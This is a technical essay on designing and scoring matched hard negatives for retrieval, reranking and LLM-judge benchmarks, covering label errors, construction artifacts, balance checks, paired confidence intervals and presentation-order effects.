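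On DuReader, a Chinese collection with more labels per query, the reranker trained on a stronger retriever's negatives scored 0.717, against 0.539 for the one trained on BM25's. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because DuReader has fewer false negatives. But each reranker sorted the results of its own retriever, and the stronger retriever had found 91% of the relevant passages, compared with 66% for BM25. Having more relevant passages to rank would raise the score whatever the quality of the negatives.

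### Relabelling negatives with language models

Checking millions of negatives by hand is too expensive, so Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used two language models. GPT-4o mini read each training query with its positives and up to 25 hard negatives, and flagged negatives that looked relevant. GPT-4o, which was more expensive and more reliable, then rechecked the flagged cases. These are the shares of queries for which it confirmed at least one false negative:

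| Dataset | Training queries | With a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 67% |
| FiQA | 5,500 | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 33% |
| FEVER | 29,096 | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 6% |
| SciDocs | 12,655 | 3% |

The percentages follow from the paper's counts, although its text gives 56% for MS MARCO. They are shares of queries, and a much smaller share of all negatives are false. Most affected queries had only one false negative. If they averaged about two, a randomly chosen hard negative for an MS MARCO query would be false about 5% of the time. The risk is greatest near the top of the ranking, which is why *Ruri* (2024), which introduced a set of Japanese embedding models, took negatives from ranks 30 to 100 and removed any that contained the query's answer.

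Thakur and colleagues tried three ways of treating the false negatives and trained two retrievers, E5 and Qwen2.5-7B, on the resulting data. The scores are average NDCG for the top ten results, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns cover only the seven test sets whose subject matter was not in the training data.

| Treatment | E5, all 16 test sets | Qwen, all 16 | E5, 7 unseen | Qwen, 7 unseen |
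|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.8 | 50.4 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| remove the whole query | 50.6 | – | 42.3 | – |
| remove the false negative | 51.1 | 50.2 | 43.1 | 43.3 |
| relabel it as a positive | 51.5 | 51.8 | 44.5 | 45.4 |

Relabelling the false negatives as positives helped both retrievers, while removing them helped E5 slightly and made Qwen slightly worse. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the additional positives. The gains don't show that the new labels are accurate enough for a test.

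Three people judged 670 of the query–negative pairs, and their labels agreed only modestly with the models' labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for GPT-4o mini. Some of GPT-4o's mistakes were basic. For a query about which of *Latin Mass Magazine* and *Saveur* is a food magazine, it accepted a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*. In other cases the original label was wrong. For a query about when the leading ice hockey league began, the labelled positive gives the founding date of one team, while the supposed negative gives the correct year, 1917.

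Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, replaced the commercial models with open ones and a more explicit rule. The language model first copies out the part of each passage that answers the query, or reports that there is none. It then ranks these excerpts:

1. A negative whose excerpt ranks above the positive's becomes a positive.
2. A negative with a lower-ranked excerpt leaves the dataset, because its status is unclear.
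3. A negative without an excerpt remains a negative.

Choi and colleagues found that relabelling and removal together produced better retrievers than either step alone. In a test, however, filtering this way could create a new shortcut, because every surviving negative lacks anything that resembles an answer. A model could pass by checking whether a passage attempts to answer the query, without checking whether the answer is right. Language models are useful for finding suspicious negatives, but GPT-4o agreed only modestly with human judges, so people should make the final decision on those that go into a test.

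### How wrong labels limit accuracy

Even a perfect judge can only guess when the two items are equally good. If a share *e* of the negatives are as good as their positives, and a further share *r* are better, the highest accuracy that a perfect judge can expect is

$$\text{Ceiling} = 1 - \frac{e}{2} - r$$

With *e* = 10% and *r* = 0, the ceiling is 95%. If *e* stays at 10% but 4% of the negatives are better than their positives, the ceiling drops to 91%.

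A model that scores well above the ceiling must be using something other than quality. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are ties, a perfect judge gets all 900 sound pairs right and about 50 of the ties, give or take 10, for a score of about 95%. To score 98%, a model has to pick the labelled positive in at least 80 of the ties. Quality can't separate those items, so the model has probably found a trace of how the evaluator made or chose them.

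Ties also hide part of a model's ability. If the model guesses on the ties and there are no reversed labels, the evaluator can estimate its accuracy on the sound pairs from its overall accuracy *A*:

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{A - e/2}{1 - e}$$

An overall accuracy of 85% with 10% ties corresponds to 89% on the sound pairs. This estimate depends on the share of ties, *e*, which the evaluator can measure only on a sample. If reviewers find 20 ties among 200 randomly chosen pairs, the true share is probably between 6% and 14%, and the ceiling between 93% and 97%.

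The evaluator should review a random sample of the pairs, or every pair, without looking at the tested model's scores. Bad labels tend to collect among the pairs that the model gets wrong, but reviewing only those pairs leaves in place the ties that it happened to get right. In the example with 100 ties, deleting only the ties marked as errors would raise a perfect judge's score from 95% to 100%, and a model that is 80% accurate on sound pairs would appear to be 81% accurate.

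### Negatives that a model can recognise by their origin

Negatives written by a language model avoid some of these labelling problems, because the writer can make sure that they are wrong. However, they may also look different from the positives. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* measured how quickly a retriever in training learned to dismiss them. Each query came with one positive, 15 mined negatives and three generated ones. The influence of a negative on the training depends on its weight:

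$$w_j = \frac{e^{s(x,\,y_j^-)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,\,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(x,\,y_k^-)/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is the similarity to the query and *τ* is a constant that controls how strongly the most similar items dominate. At the start of training, the average generated negative had a weight of 0.058, about 1.3 times that of a mined one. Late in training, its weight had fallen by a factor of about 1,400 to 0.00004, only 0.5% of the weight of a mined negative.

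The drop alone doesn't prove that the retriever recognised machine-written text. Many of the generated negatives were vague or off topic, so they may just have been easy. A comparison of retrievers trained on different negatives is stronger evidence. The scores are again NDCG for the top ten results, on four search benchmarks.

| Negatives in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
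|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 66.5 | 54.5 | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| mined | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| generated | 0.0 | 6.8 | under 0.1 | 0.0 |
| generated by an improved method | 34.6 | 11.2 | under 0.1 | 0.0 |
| mined and generated | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |

With only generated negatives, every positive came from the collection and every negative from a language model, so the retriever could succeed in training by recognising machine-written text. This doesn't help in a real search, where every candidate comes from the collection. Easiness can't explain a score of zero, because random negatives are easy too and training on them works well.

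In the improved method, a language model lists what the query requires, changes the positive so that it violates one requirement, and imitates the style of passages from the collection. When the researchers grouped passages by their embeddings, 24% of the ordinary generated negatives fell into groups containing only such negatives. The improved method reduced this to 3%. But training on the improved negatives alone still failed completely on two of the four benchmarks, so a trained model could probably still distinguish them from real passages. Evaluators should therefore not accept generated negatives just because they look well mixed with real passages in an embedding plot.

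Combining the improved negatives with mined ones did work, as long as training also penalised the model for giving all the generated negatives similar scores. This produced the best result on every benchmark, including 59.0 on TriviaQA, compared with 57.6 without the penalty. The penalty doesn't help in a test, because the evaluator can't control how the tested model was trained.

### Giving positives and negatives the same history

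In a test, the evaluator can instead pass the positives through the same generator that produced the negatives. If a language model creates the negative by changing the date in a passage, it should also create the positive by rewording the passage without changing the date. Both items then contain machine-written text, and the edits should be similar in size.

A model may still be able to detect the changed date without reading the query. For example, if a passage says that a museum opened in 1904 to celebrate the new century, changing the year to 1931 makes the sentence odd. In a search test, the evaluator can add a second query that the edited passage answers correctly, as NevIR does with its document pairs. This isn't possible in a test of factual correctness, because a false statement is false whatever the query. There, the evaluator can start half of the pairs from a wrong answer and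 have the generator correct it, so that the changed version is the positive as often as the negative.

A useful control pairs some original positives with faithful rewrites. Both items are equally good, so a ranker that ignores their origin should prefer the rewrite about half the time. If it prefers the original in 70% of these pairs, it could also be rejecting edited negatives because they were edited.

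Another option is to discard negatives that a model can identify from construction artifacts alone. Beňová and colleagues note that SugarCrepe removed wrong captions that a model could reject without seeing the image. This removes only the artifacts that model can detect, so a different model may detect others.

### When matching one feature unbalances another

Selection can leave a trace even if nobody edits anything. Chatterjee (2026), in *Entities as Retrieval Signals*, studied models that rank the people, places and other entities in news articles by their relevance to a query. The positives were entities that appeared in relevant articles but in none of the irrelevant ones among the candidates. The negatives differed from them in how many of the collection's 528,000 articles mentioned them:

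| Entities | Median number of articles |
|---|---|
| positives | 27 |
| random negatives | 84 |
| mined negatives | 7 |

Mining found entities closer in meaning to the query, but it also reversed the rarity cue. A model can gain by preferring the rarer entity when the negatives are random and the more common entity when they are mined. Chatterjee suggests that a ranker may learn to use rarity this way but did not test it, and the medians alone don't show how accurate such a rule would be.

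Chatterjee also found that 48.5% of the mined negatives were relevant to other queries, compared with 84.2% of the random ones. Chatterjee treats this overlap as contamination, but it is useful in a ranking test because a fixed preference for or against an entity can't be right for both queries. About half of the mined negatives weren't relevant to any other query, so a model could learn to reject them regardless of the query.

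*Entity Linking in 100 Languages* (2020) describes an extreme form of this imbalance. An entity that appears only once in the original training data can appear hundreds or thousands of times as a mined negative. The paper limits each entity to ten mined negatives for every time it appears as a positive. In a test, each entity should appear equally often as a positive and as a negative, so that the label can't be predicted from the entity alone.

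Filtering out false negatives can cause an imbalance too. *EASE* (2022) chooses negatives of the same type as the positive entity, so Walt Disney Animation Studios can be a negative for Studio Ghibli. It excludes any entity that appears on the same Wikipedia page as the positive, because the two may be too closely related. This probably reduces the number of wrong labels, but the remaining negatives may be less related to the text than the positive is, and matching by type doesn't make them equally famous.

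### Balance tables and a classifier for the matched features

A balance table shows such side effects. It lists each feature for the positives and the negatives, including features that the evaluator did not try to match, together with the accuracy of a rule that prefers the higher value. This table describes an invented test of 1,000 pairs, except that the two medians are from Chatterjee's data:

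| Feature | Positives | Negatives | Accuracy of "higher wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean number of words | 142 | 144 | 49% |
| on the query's topic | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| share of the query's words in the passage | 0.61 | 0.60 | 51% |
| median number of articles that mention the main entity | 27 | 7 | 71% |
| edited by a language model | 0% | 40% | 30% |

Length, topic and shared words are balanced, but a model can still prefer the more widely mentioned entity or the unedited passage. Editing identifies the negative in 40% of the pairs. If entity frequency gives 71% accuracy on the rest, a rule that uses both cues is right about 83% of the time.

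The evaluator could repair the test by sorting entities into frequency bands and drawing each negative from the same band as its positive. The generator should also reword 40% of the positives, chosen independently of which negatives it edited. New negatives need the same label check as the old ones. The evaluator also needs to remeasure the features, even if the instructions called for a match, as the unequal answer lengths in RM-Bench show.

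Positives and negatives can also have the same average on a feature but different distributions. Suppose every positive has about 140 words, while half of the negatives have 80 and half have 200. The means are equal and "longer wins" scores 50%, but a rule that prefers the passage closer to 140 words is always right. The evaluator should train a classifier that can learn this kind of rule, such as a decision tree, on all the matched features together. The classifier should score near 50% on anchors it did not see in training.

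The evaluator also needs a partial-input baseline, trained on the items without the anchor, to look for construction artifacts that nobody listed. If the baseline scores 60%, the pairs it ranks most confidently are the best ones to read first.

### Acceptance checklist

An evaluator can accept a set of negatives if it meets these conditions:

1. At least two people have compared the items in a random sample of 200 or more pairs, in random order and without seeing the labels or any model's scores. They could answer that the items were equally good.
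2. The evaluator has removed or corrected the bad pairs found, and reports the estimated share of ties and reversed labels that remain, with the resulting ceiling.
3. Positives and negatives have gone through the same generator or edits equally often, and rankers show no clear preference between originals and faithful rewrites.
4. No rule in the balance table is further from 50% than chance would explain, either overall or within each kind of anchor.
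5. The classifier trained on the matched features and the one trained on the items without anchors both score near 50% on new anchors.
6. The evaluator has repeated the checks after the last deletion, replacement or edit.

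## Scoring matched negatives against a control

If a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly when the negatives share the positives' topic, that could be a large drop from its score on easier negatives or no drop at all. The evaluator therefore also needs a control score, from negatives that the model can reject by topic alone. The two scores are comparable only if they use the same anchors, the same positives and the same rule for deciding which item wins. Each anchor then gives two results, one with its control negative and one with its matched negative. If the evaluator deletes an anchor because its matched negative is as good as the positive, the evaluator also has to delete it from the control so that both scores cover the same anchors.

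### Four sources of negatives for the same queries

The image–text study by Beňová and colleagues, which reported CLIP's drop from 95.6% to 23.3%, follows this design. It covers six models and two benchmarks. In SVO-Probes, the wrong photograph differs from the caption in its subject, verb or object. In SugarCrepe, the wrong caption has an object, attribute or relation changed so that it no longer fits the photograph.

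The researchers used 100 captions and 100 images from each benchmark as queries. They took the negatives from the benchmark's designers, from random draws, from the top ten results of other models, and from the tested model's own top ten. They used a retrieved item as a negative only if a human annotator or o3 had judged it wrong. This table gives the share of negatives that scored below the best correct item, from the lowest of the six models to the highest:

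| Negatives | SVO-Probes, caption queries | SVO-Probes, image queries | SugarCrepe, image queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 96–99% | 98–100% | 100% |
| handcrafted by the designers | 87–95% | 85–96% | 91–98% |
| retrieved only by other models | 77–85% | 77–88% | 97–100% |
| retrieved by the tested model | 23–40% | 19–46% | 64–88% |

The result in the last row is circular. If the positive isn't in the model's top ten, every negative from that list outscores it by definition. A model that made one mistake in a thousand would still score 0% on a test made up only of its mistakes. Beňová and colleagues include these negatives only as a lower reference point.

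The same selection makes the third row slightly too favourable. It leaves out everything in the tested model's top ten, so a negative can beat the positive only if the positive is also outside the top ten. On SVO-Probes, the positive was outside the top ten for 40 to 72 of the 100 queries, depending on the model and query type. On those queries, it beat 79–91% of the handcrafted negatives but only 63–74% of those retrieved by other models. The handcrafted negatives on SVO-Probes were therefore clearly easier than the retrieved ones, by more than the table suggests.

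On SugarCrepe the order is reversed, but the evidence is weaker. The correct caption was in the top ten for 78–95% of the image queries, which means few negatives from outside the top ten could score higher than it. When Beňová and colleagues combined all the retrieved negatives, including the tested model's own, accuracy was within five points of accuracy on the handcrafted negatives.

The SugarCrepe scores also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Each photograph has five correct captions, and the table uses whichever one the model scores highest. When the researchers used only the caption that the designers had altered to make the negative, accuracy on the handcrafted negatives fell to 69–80%. The handcrafted negatives were still harder than the negatives from other models, but comparing scores across the two rules would have shown a large drop caused only by the change in rule.

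An evaluator can avoid the selection problem by mining negatives with a fixed set of retrievers that are not being tested and keeping all their wrong results, whether or not a tested model also retrieves them. Every model is then tested on the same negatives. In the study, the negatives differed slightly between models because they depended on what each model had retrieved.

### How missing labels distorted the retrieval scores

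Beňová and colleagues also used the benchmarks as ordinary search tasks, in which a model must find a correct item in the whole collection. The models' first result was correct for only 6–21% of the 100 queries according to SVO-Probes' labels, but human annotators accepted it for 54–90%. Most of the apparent errors were correct items that nobody had labelled.

Some labels were probably still wrong after the annotators' check, so the researchers repeated the comparison of handcrafted and retrieved negatives on stricter subsets. For image queries, they kept only the retrieved negatives that all three annotators had rejected. The handcrafted negatives were still 4 to 8 points easier, although for two models the difference was not significant at the 5% level. In another test, covering both kinds of query, they kept only negatives that o3 had also rejected. The difference was then 6 to 9 points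 and significant for every model.

A model's success on the handcrafted negatives did not predict whether its first search result for the same query was correct. Where the positive scored higher than every handcrafted negative, the first result was correct for 52–91% of queries, depending on the model. For the remaining queries, the range was 53–86%. Each model failed on the handcrafted negatives for only 14 to 35 queries, so the study could have missed a moderate association.

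There is good reason to expect a weak one, though. In a search, the first result has to beat every wrong item in the collection. The positive beat ten negatives from other models at once for 41–74% of queries. It took between 209 and 431 random negatives to bring the success rate that low. Developers who want to know how well a model searches should therefore measure that directly, by having people check the top results.

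### Using other anchors' negatives as the control

Random negatives are a poor control if they differ from the matched ones in more than the shortcut. For example, the matched negatives may be longer, come from better websites or contain machine-written text, and any of these could cause the drop.

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, solve most of this problem by using each question's hard negatives as the random documents for other questions. Their benchmark measures question answering, not ranking. A language model receives one of 270 questions together with the document that answers it, either alone or among two or four other documents. The hard negatives share the answering document's topic but don't contain the answer. The random documents come from a pool of 339 hard negatives, excluding those for the current question. Both kinds have therefore gone through the same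 selection, and all have 10 to 40 pages. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

| Model | No other documents | Two hard / two random | Four hard / four random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% / 76.7% | 70.7% / 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% / 72.2% | 72.6% / 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% / 72.6% | 68.2% / 70.7% |

Hard negatives lowered GPT-5 mini's scores by 3.0 and 4.1 points more than random documents did. The difference is significant when the two results are pooled (p = 0.016). The other models show no consistent pattern. With one run per question and such small differences, the study is modest evidence that one model is sensitive to similar topics.

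The page counts are close, but the input with hard negatives contained more text than the control, by 11% with two documents and 6% with four. Luo and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out an effect of length. Any effect is probably small, because adding four random documents tripled the amount of text but lowered GPT-5 mini's score by only 1.5 points.

In a ranking test, two anchors on different topics can swap their matched negatives to create controls. For example, a question about boiling eggs gets the negative written for a question about orchids as its control, and vice versa. Each negative then appears once among the matched pairs and once among the controls, so the negatives in both sets have the same lengths, sources and editing history. The swap works best between anchors whose positives have similar lengths, because otherwise the negatives in the control pairs don't match the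 positives in length.

This control can't replace the checks for construction artifacts. A model that recognises machine-written negatives will reject them in both sets. It may then score close to 100% on both, and the lack of a drop would wrongly suggest that it doesn't use topic.

### Estimating how often a model follows the shortcut

A model's scores can also give a rough estimate of how often it follows the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is "longer wins", the positive always has 200 words, and each negative comes in versions of 100, 200 and 400 words. Assume the model chooses by length on a share *s* of the pairs and by content on the rest, where it is right with probability *a* regardless of the lengths. When the lengths are equal, choosing by length amounts to guessing.

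| Direction of the shortcut | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| favours the positive | *s* + (1 − *s*)*a* |
| balanced | *s*/2 + (1 − *s*)*a* |
| favours the negative | (1 − *s*)*a* |

Subtracting the last row from the first leaves *s*. If the model scores 90% when the positive is longer and 55% when the negative is longer, then

$$s = 0.90 - 0.55 = 0.35, \qquad a = \frac{0.55}{1 - 0.35} \approx 0.85$$

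The predicted accuracy at equal length is 0.175 + 0.55 = 72.5%. Under these assumptions, it is always the midpoint of the other two scores, so the evaluator can test the assumptions by measuring accuracy at equal length.

A balanced score well above the midpoint suggests a different explanation. For example, the model might use both content and length on every pair, with a fixed bonus for length, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of a correct ranking are 2.20 at 90% accuracy and 0.20 at 55%, so a fixed bonus would put the log-odds at equal length halfway between them, at 1.20, which corresponds to 77% accuracy. That is only about four points above the midpoint of 72.5%. With 400 anchors, the balanced score alone has a margin of error that large, so telling the two explanations apart takes a few thousand anchors. Skywork's results on RM-Bench fit a fixed bonus better. Its accuracy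 on normal pairs was 74.7%, while a fixed bonus predicts 73% and the midpoint of its easy and hard scores is 67.8%.

Whichever explanation is right, the 35-point difference is the net share of anchors on which reversing the shortcut turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. The value of *a* is less certain, because if the model relies on length mainly when the content is hard to judge, the 85% describes the easier pairs and overstates its ability on the whole set.

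Psychologists have a similar problem when they try to separate deliberate memory from automatic familiarity. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes an experiment on this by Larry Jacoby and colleagues. Participants read a list of names and learned that none of them was famous. Later they had to pick out famous names. Those who had been distracted while reading were more likely to call a name from the list famous than a new non-famous name, because it seemed familiar and they didn't remember why. Those who had read with full attention were less likely to do so. Jacoby later developed a procedure to estimate how much each process contributes, but it assumes that the two are independent, which psychologists have disputed.

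Sometimes the evaluator has only a control in which the shortcut always favours the positive, and a balanced set of matched negatives. The expected drop is then *s*/2, so *s* is twice the observed drop. If a share *q* of the control negatives happens to match the positives on the shortcut feature, the estimate becomes

$$s = \frac{2 \times \text{drop}}{1 - q}$$

### The uncertainty of a paired drop

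Suppose a model gives these results on 400 anchors:

| | Right with the matched negative | Wrong with the matched negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the control** | 256 | 80 |
| **Wrong with the control** | 24 | 40 |

Its accuracy is 84% with the control and 70% with the matched negatives, a drop of 14 points. Only the 80 and the 24 contribute to the drop, since the other anchors give the same result both times. With *b* = 80, *c* = 24 and *n* = 400, the standard error is

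$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{96.16}}{400} \approx 0.0245$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.8 points, so the drop is probably between 9 and 19 points. If the control always favours the positive, the estimate of *s* is 28%, with twice the margin of the drop.

Treating the two scores as independent samples would give a margin of 5.8 points. The paired margin is smaller because an anchor that is easy with one negative tends to be easy with the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same calculation for comparing two language models on the same questions, and notes that the extra precision requires no new data.

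Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a test. If about a quarter of the anchors are likely to change their result, as here, a test needs about 800 anchors to detect a true drop of 5 points four times out of five.

With few anchors, the margin above is only a rough guide. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 80 to 24 if each change were equally likely to go either way. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They found the usual exact version too cautious and recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. In one of their medical examples, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other, and the exact test gives p = 0.053 while the mid-*p* test gives 0.035. There are also better intervals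 for small samples, such as Tango's, which did well in a comparison reviewed in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*.

### Resampling whole anchors

Many tests have several negatives for each anchor. A test with 400 anchors and five negatives each has 2,000 pairs, but if an anchor is an obscure question, all five of its pairs may be difficult. If the five results for each anchor always agreed, the test would contain only 400 independent results, and a standard error that treated all 2,000 as independent would be too small by a factor of 2.2.

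Miller found such an effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating all questions as independent. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger, so evaluators have to calculate the correction from their data rather than apply a fixed one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40–60% too small.

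Bootstrapping by anchor is an easy way to get a correct interval:

1. For each anchor, average the results over its control negatives and over its matched negatives, and subtract the second average from the first.
2. Draw 400 anchors at random from the 400, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the average drop for the drawn anchors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

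If anchors share items, the evaluator should draw all of them or none. This applies to anchors that have exchanged negatives and to queries about the same pair of documents. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

### Ties

Ties can inflate the drop, because a model with coarse scores is more likely to give the same score to two similar items. Suppose a judge that grades answers from 1 to 5 ties on 2% of the control pairs and 22% of the matched pairs. The drop is 10 percentage points larger if ties count as errors than if they count as half correct. The evaluator should count ties as half correct and report the share of ties next to each score.

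With half points, an anchor's result is no longer just right or wrong, so McNemar's test doesn't apply directly. The bootstrap still works.

### Both presentation orders

The order of two answers often affects an LLM judge that reads both in one prompt, but it can't affect a reward model that scores each one separately. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot answers that contain advertising, tested eight judges with the answers in both orders. On average, swapping the answers produced an inconsistent verdict in 31% of cases, and the most stable judge was inconsistent in 24%.

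The evaluator should therefore run each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 600 of 1,000 pairs and wrong in both on 100, and picks whichever item comes first on the other 300. Its score depends on how the evaluator combines the orders:

| Scoring | This judge | Always picks the first item | Guesses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive always first | 90% | 100% | 50% |
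| positive always second | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| average of both orders | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| correct only if right in both orders | 60% | 0% | 25% |

Tong and colleagues use the last rule for pairs of papers, and NevIR similarly requires both queries about a pair of documents to be right. This rule is useful for exposing a fixed preference, but it exaggerates the drop from control to matched negatives, because swapping the order changes judges' verdicts most often on close pairs. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had language models compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking and 66% of the closest pairs. If a judge were 96% consistent on control pairs and 66% consistent on matched pairs, requiring both orders to be right would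 make the drop 15 points larger than averaging the two orders would.

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs matters little when the goal is to rank a set of texts. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the accuracy of the overall ranking correlated strongly with consistency on distant pairs (0.90) and only weakly with consistency on close ones (0.25). In a test with matched negatives, however, the evaluator wants to measure the close pairs, so a changed verdict on one should count as half a point, like a tie, and not be excluded.

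Judges that grade their preference provide more information. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes verdicts from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), where A is the item shown first. If *v₁* is the verdict with the positive first and *v₂* the verdict with the positive second, then

$$\text{preference for the positive} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad \text{preference for the first position} = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}$$

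A judge that answers "A much better" with the positive first and "A slightly better" after the swap has a preference of 0.5 for the positive and 1.5 for the first position. The calculation treats the steps between grades as equal and is less reliable near the ends of the scale, where a strong preference can't increase further.

Judging a pair in both orders counts as one comparison. If the evaluator runs 400 anchors with two negatives each in both orders, the judge produces 1,600 verdicts, but the confidence interval should still come from resampling the 400 anchors.

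## What accuracy on matched negatives does and does not show

A model that uses only the matched features should score 50% on matched negatives, so a model that scores clearly higher must be using something else. To see why, let *f⁺* be the matched features of the positive and *f⁻* those of the negative. Matching is complete if every combination of values is as likely one way round as the other. For any score *s* that depends only on these features,

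$$P\left(s(f^+) > s(f^-)\right) = P\left(s(f^-) > s(f^+)\right)$$

If ties count as half a point, the expected accuracy is then 50%, however complicated the rule is. If the rule can also depend on the anchor, the match has to hold within each kind of anchor.

Real matching is never exact, so comparing the ranker with a classifier trained on the matched features is fairer than comparing it with chance. Suppose this classifier scores 54% and the ranker scores 72% on 1,000 pairs, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The matched features then explain the ranker's score poorly, but we can't tell from this result what other information the ranker uses.

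### Other explanations for a high score

The invented answer reader from the first example scored 80% on same-topic negatives. A rule that counts how many of the question's words occur in each passage might score as well, if answers tend to repeat the question. An evaluator who has matched the passages only on topic can't tell the two apart. Matching the passages on another feature rules out one more such explanation if accuracy doesn't fall, but the evaluator can only match features that somebody has thought of.

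Combinations of features are easier to miss. Here is an invented test in which neither length nor headings predict the label alone:

| Share of pairs | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| half | long, no headings | long, headings |
| half | short, headings | short, no headings |

Suppose the two answers in each pair are equally long and only one has headings. The answer with headings is better in the short pairs, which make up half the set, and worse in the long pairs. Choosing the longer answer always gives a tie, and choosing the one with headings is right half the time, but a model that rewards headings in short answers and penalizes them in long ones gets every pair right. A weighted sum of length and headings would miss this pattern, so the classifier for the matched features has to allow for interactions. The code words that Feng and colleagues added to premises and hypotheses worked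 the same way.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes a training set that labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative, so each of the four words occurs equally often with both labels. A model can classify every training example correctly either by learning how negation works or by memorising the four phrases. A model that memorises them will label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

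### Lost shortcuts and harder pairs

A drop in accuracy from the control to the matched negatives also doesn't show by itself that the ranker used topic as a shortcut. Negatives that share the positive's topic are usually closer to the positive in content too, so even a ranker that never used topic may make more mistakes on them. The estimates of shortcut use in the previous section assume that this doesn't happen.

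Human accuracy on the same pairs helps explain a drop in a model's accuracy. Suppose the model falls from 90% to 70% on matched pairs. If people fall from 98% to 78%, the matched pairs are harder, and the model's drop is not evidence of a shortcut. If people stay at 96%, they can still see a difference between the answers, so the model either relied on the shortcut or can't judge finer differences in content. To find out which, the evaluator can change the shortcut while keeping the content the same, for example by testing long and short versions of the same wrong answer. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answers can replace the human judges.

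The human score also provides a baseline for judging the classifier's accuracy. On Tan and colleagues' matched tweets, people averaged 61.3%, so the classifier's 66.5% is better than it looks on its own.

### Scores near or below 50%

A score near 50% may mean that the model can't judge the content, that many labels are wrong, or that the matching removed the difference the test was supposed to measure. This last problem is called overmatching. Suppose a test measures how completely an answer explains the causes of a war, and the positive gives four causes while the negative gives one. Matching the answers on the number of causes removes the reason the positive is better. Matching on length also tends to reduce this difference, since four causes take more words than one.

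If human reviewers also score about 50%, the problem is in the pairs. When reviewers often prefer the labelled negative, some labels are probably reversed. When they call most pairs ties, the evaluator should show them the versions from before matching. If they can tell which of those is better, the matching removed the signal.

Accuracy well below 50% usually means that the model follows a cue that favours the negative, unless many labels are reversed. It doesn't show that the model lacks the ability being tested. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report a clear case on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in hard pairs and the plainer style in easy ones. They trained Qwen3-4B as a reward model both in the usual way and with their own method, which gives less weight to training pairs whose ranking depends on surface features.

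| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy + hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 132.6% |
| DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 141.1% |

The last column checks whether a model can judge content at all. A model that can't, and either follows the style or guesses, gains on easy pairs exactly what it loses on hard ones, so its two scores add up to 100%. Both models' totals are far above that. The second model scores 50.0% on hard pairs because its judgement of content and its bias toward style happen to cancel out there. Its 78.2% on normal pairs shows that it isn't guessing.

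### The dispute over balancing

Researchers disagree about which features should be balanced at all. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label:

$$P(y = 1 \mid x_i = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every feature } i$$

The word "amazing" usually occurs in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be sarcastic or follow a "not". On one view, a model that relies on the word has learned how often it appears in positive reviews, which is different from understanding the review.

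Gardner and colleagues model the source of such correlations as selective rejection. Suppose a dataset builder starts from balanced examples and throws out a share *r* of those in which "amazing" occurs with a negative label. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share of positive labels is

$$\frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With *r* = 0.2, this is 55.6%. The deviation from 50% is about 1.1 standard errors if the word occurs 100 times and 11 if it occurs 10,000 times. A larger dataset built in the same way is no more biased, but a statistical test can detect more of its correlations.

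One study tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, the language inference dataset, and found far more words correlated with labels than earlier studies had reported. Models pick up these correlations too. When the researchers gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as its whole input, the average probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most associated with that label than for the least associated ones. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

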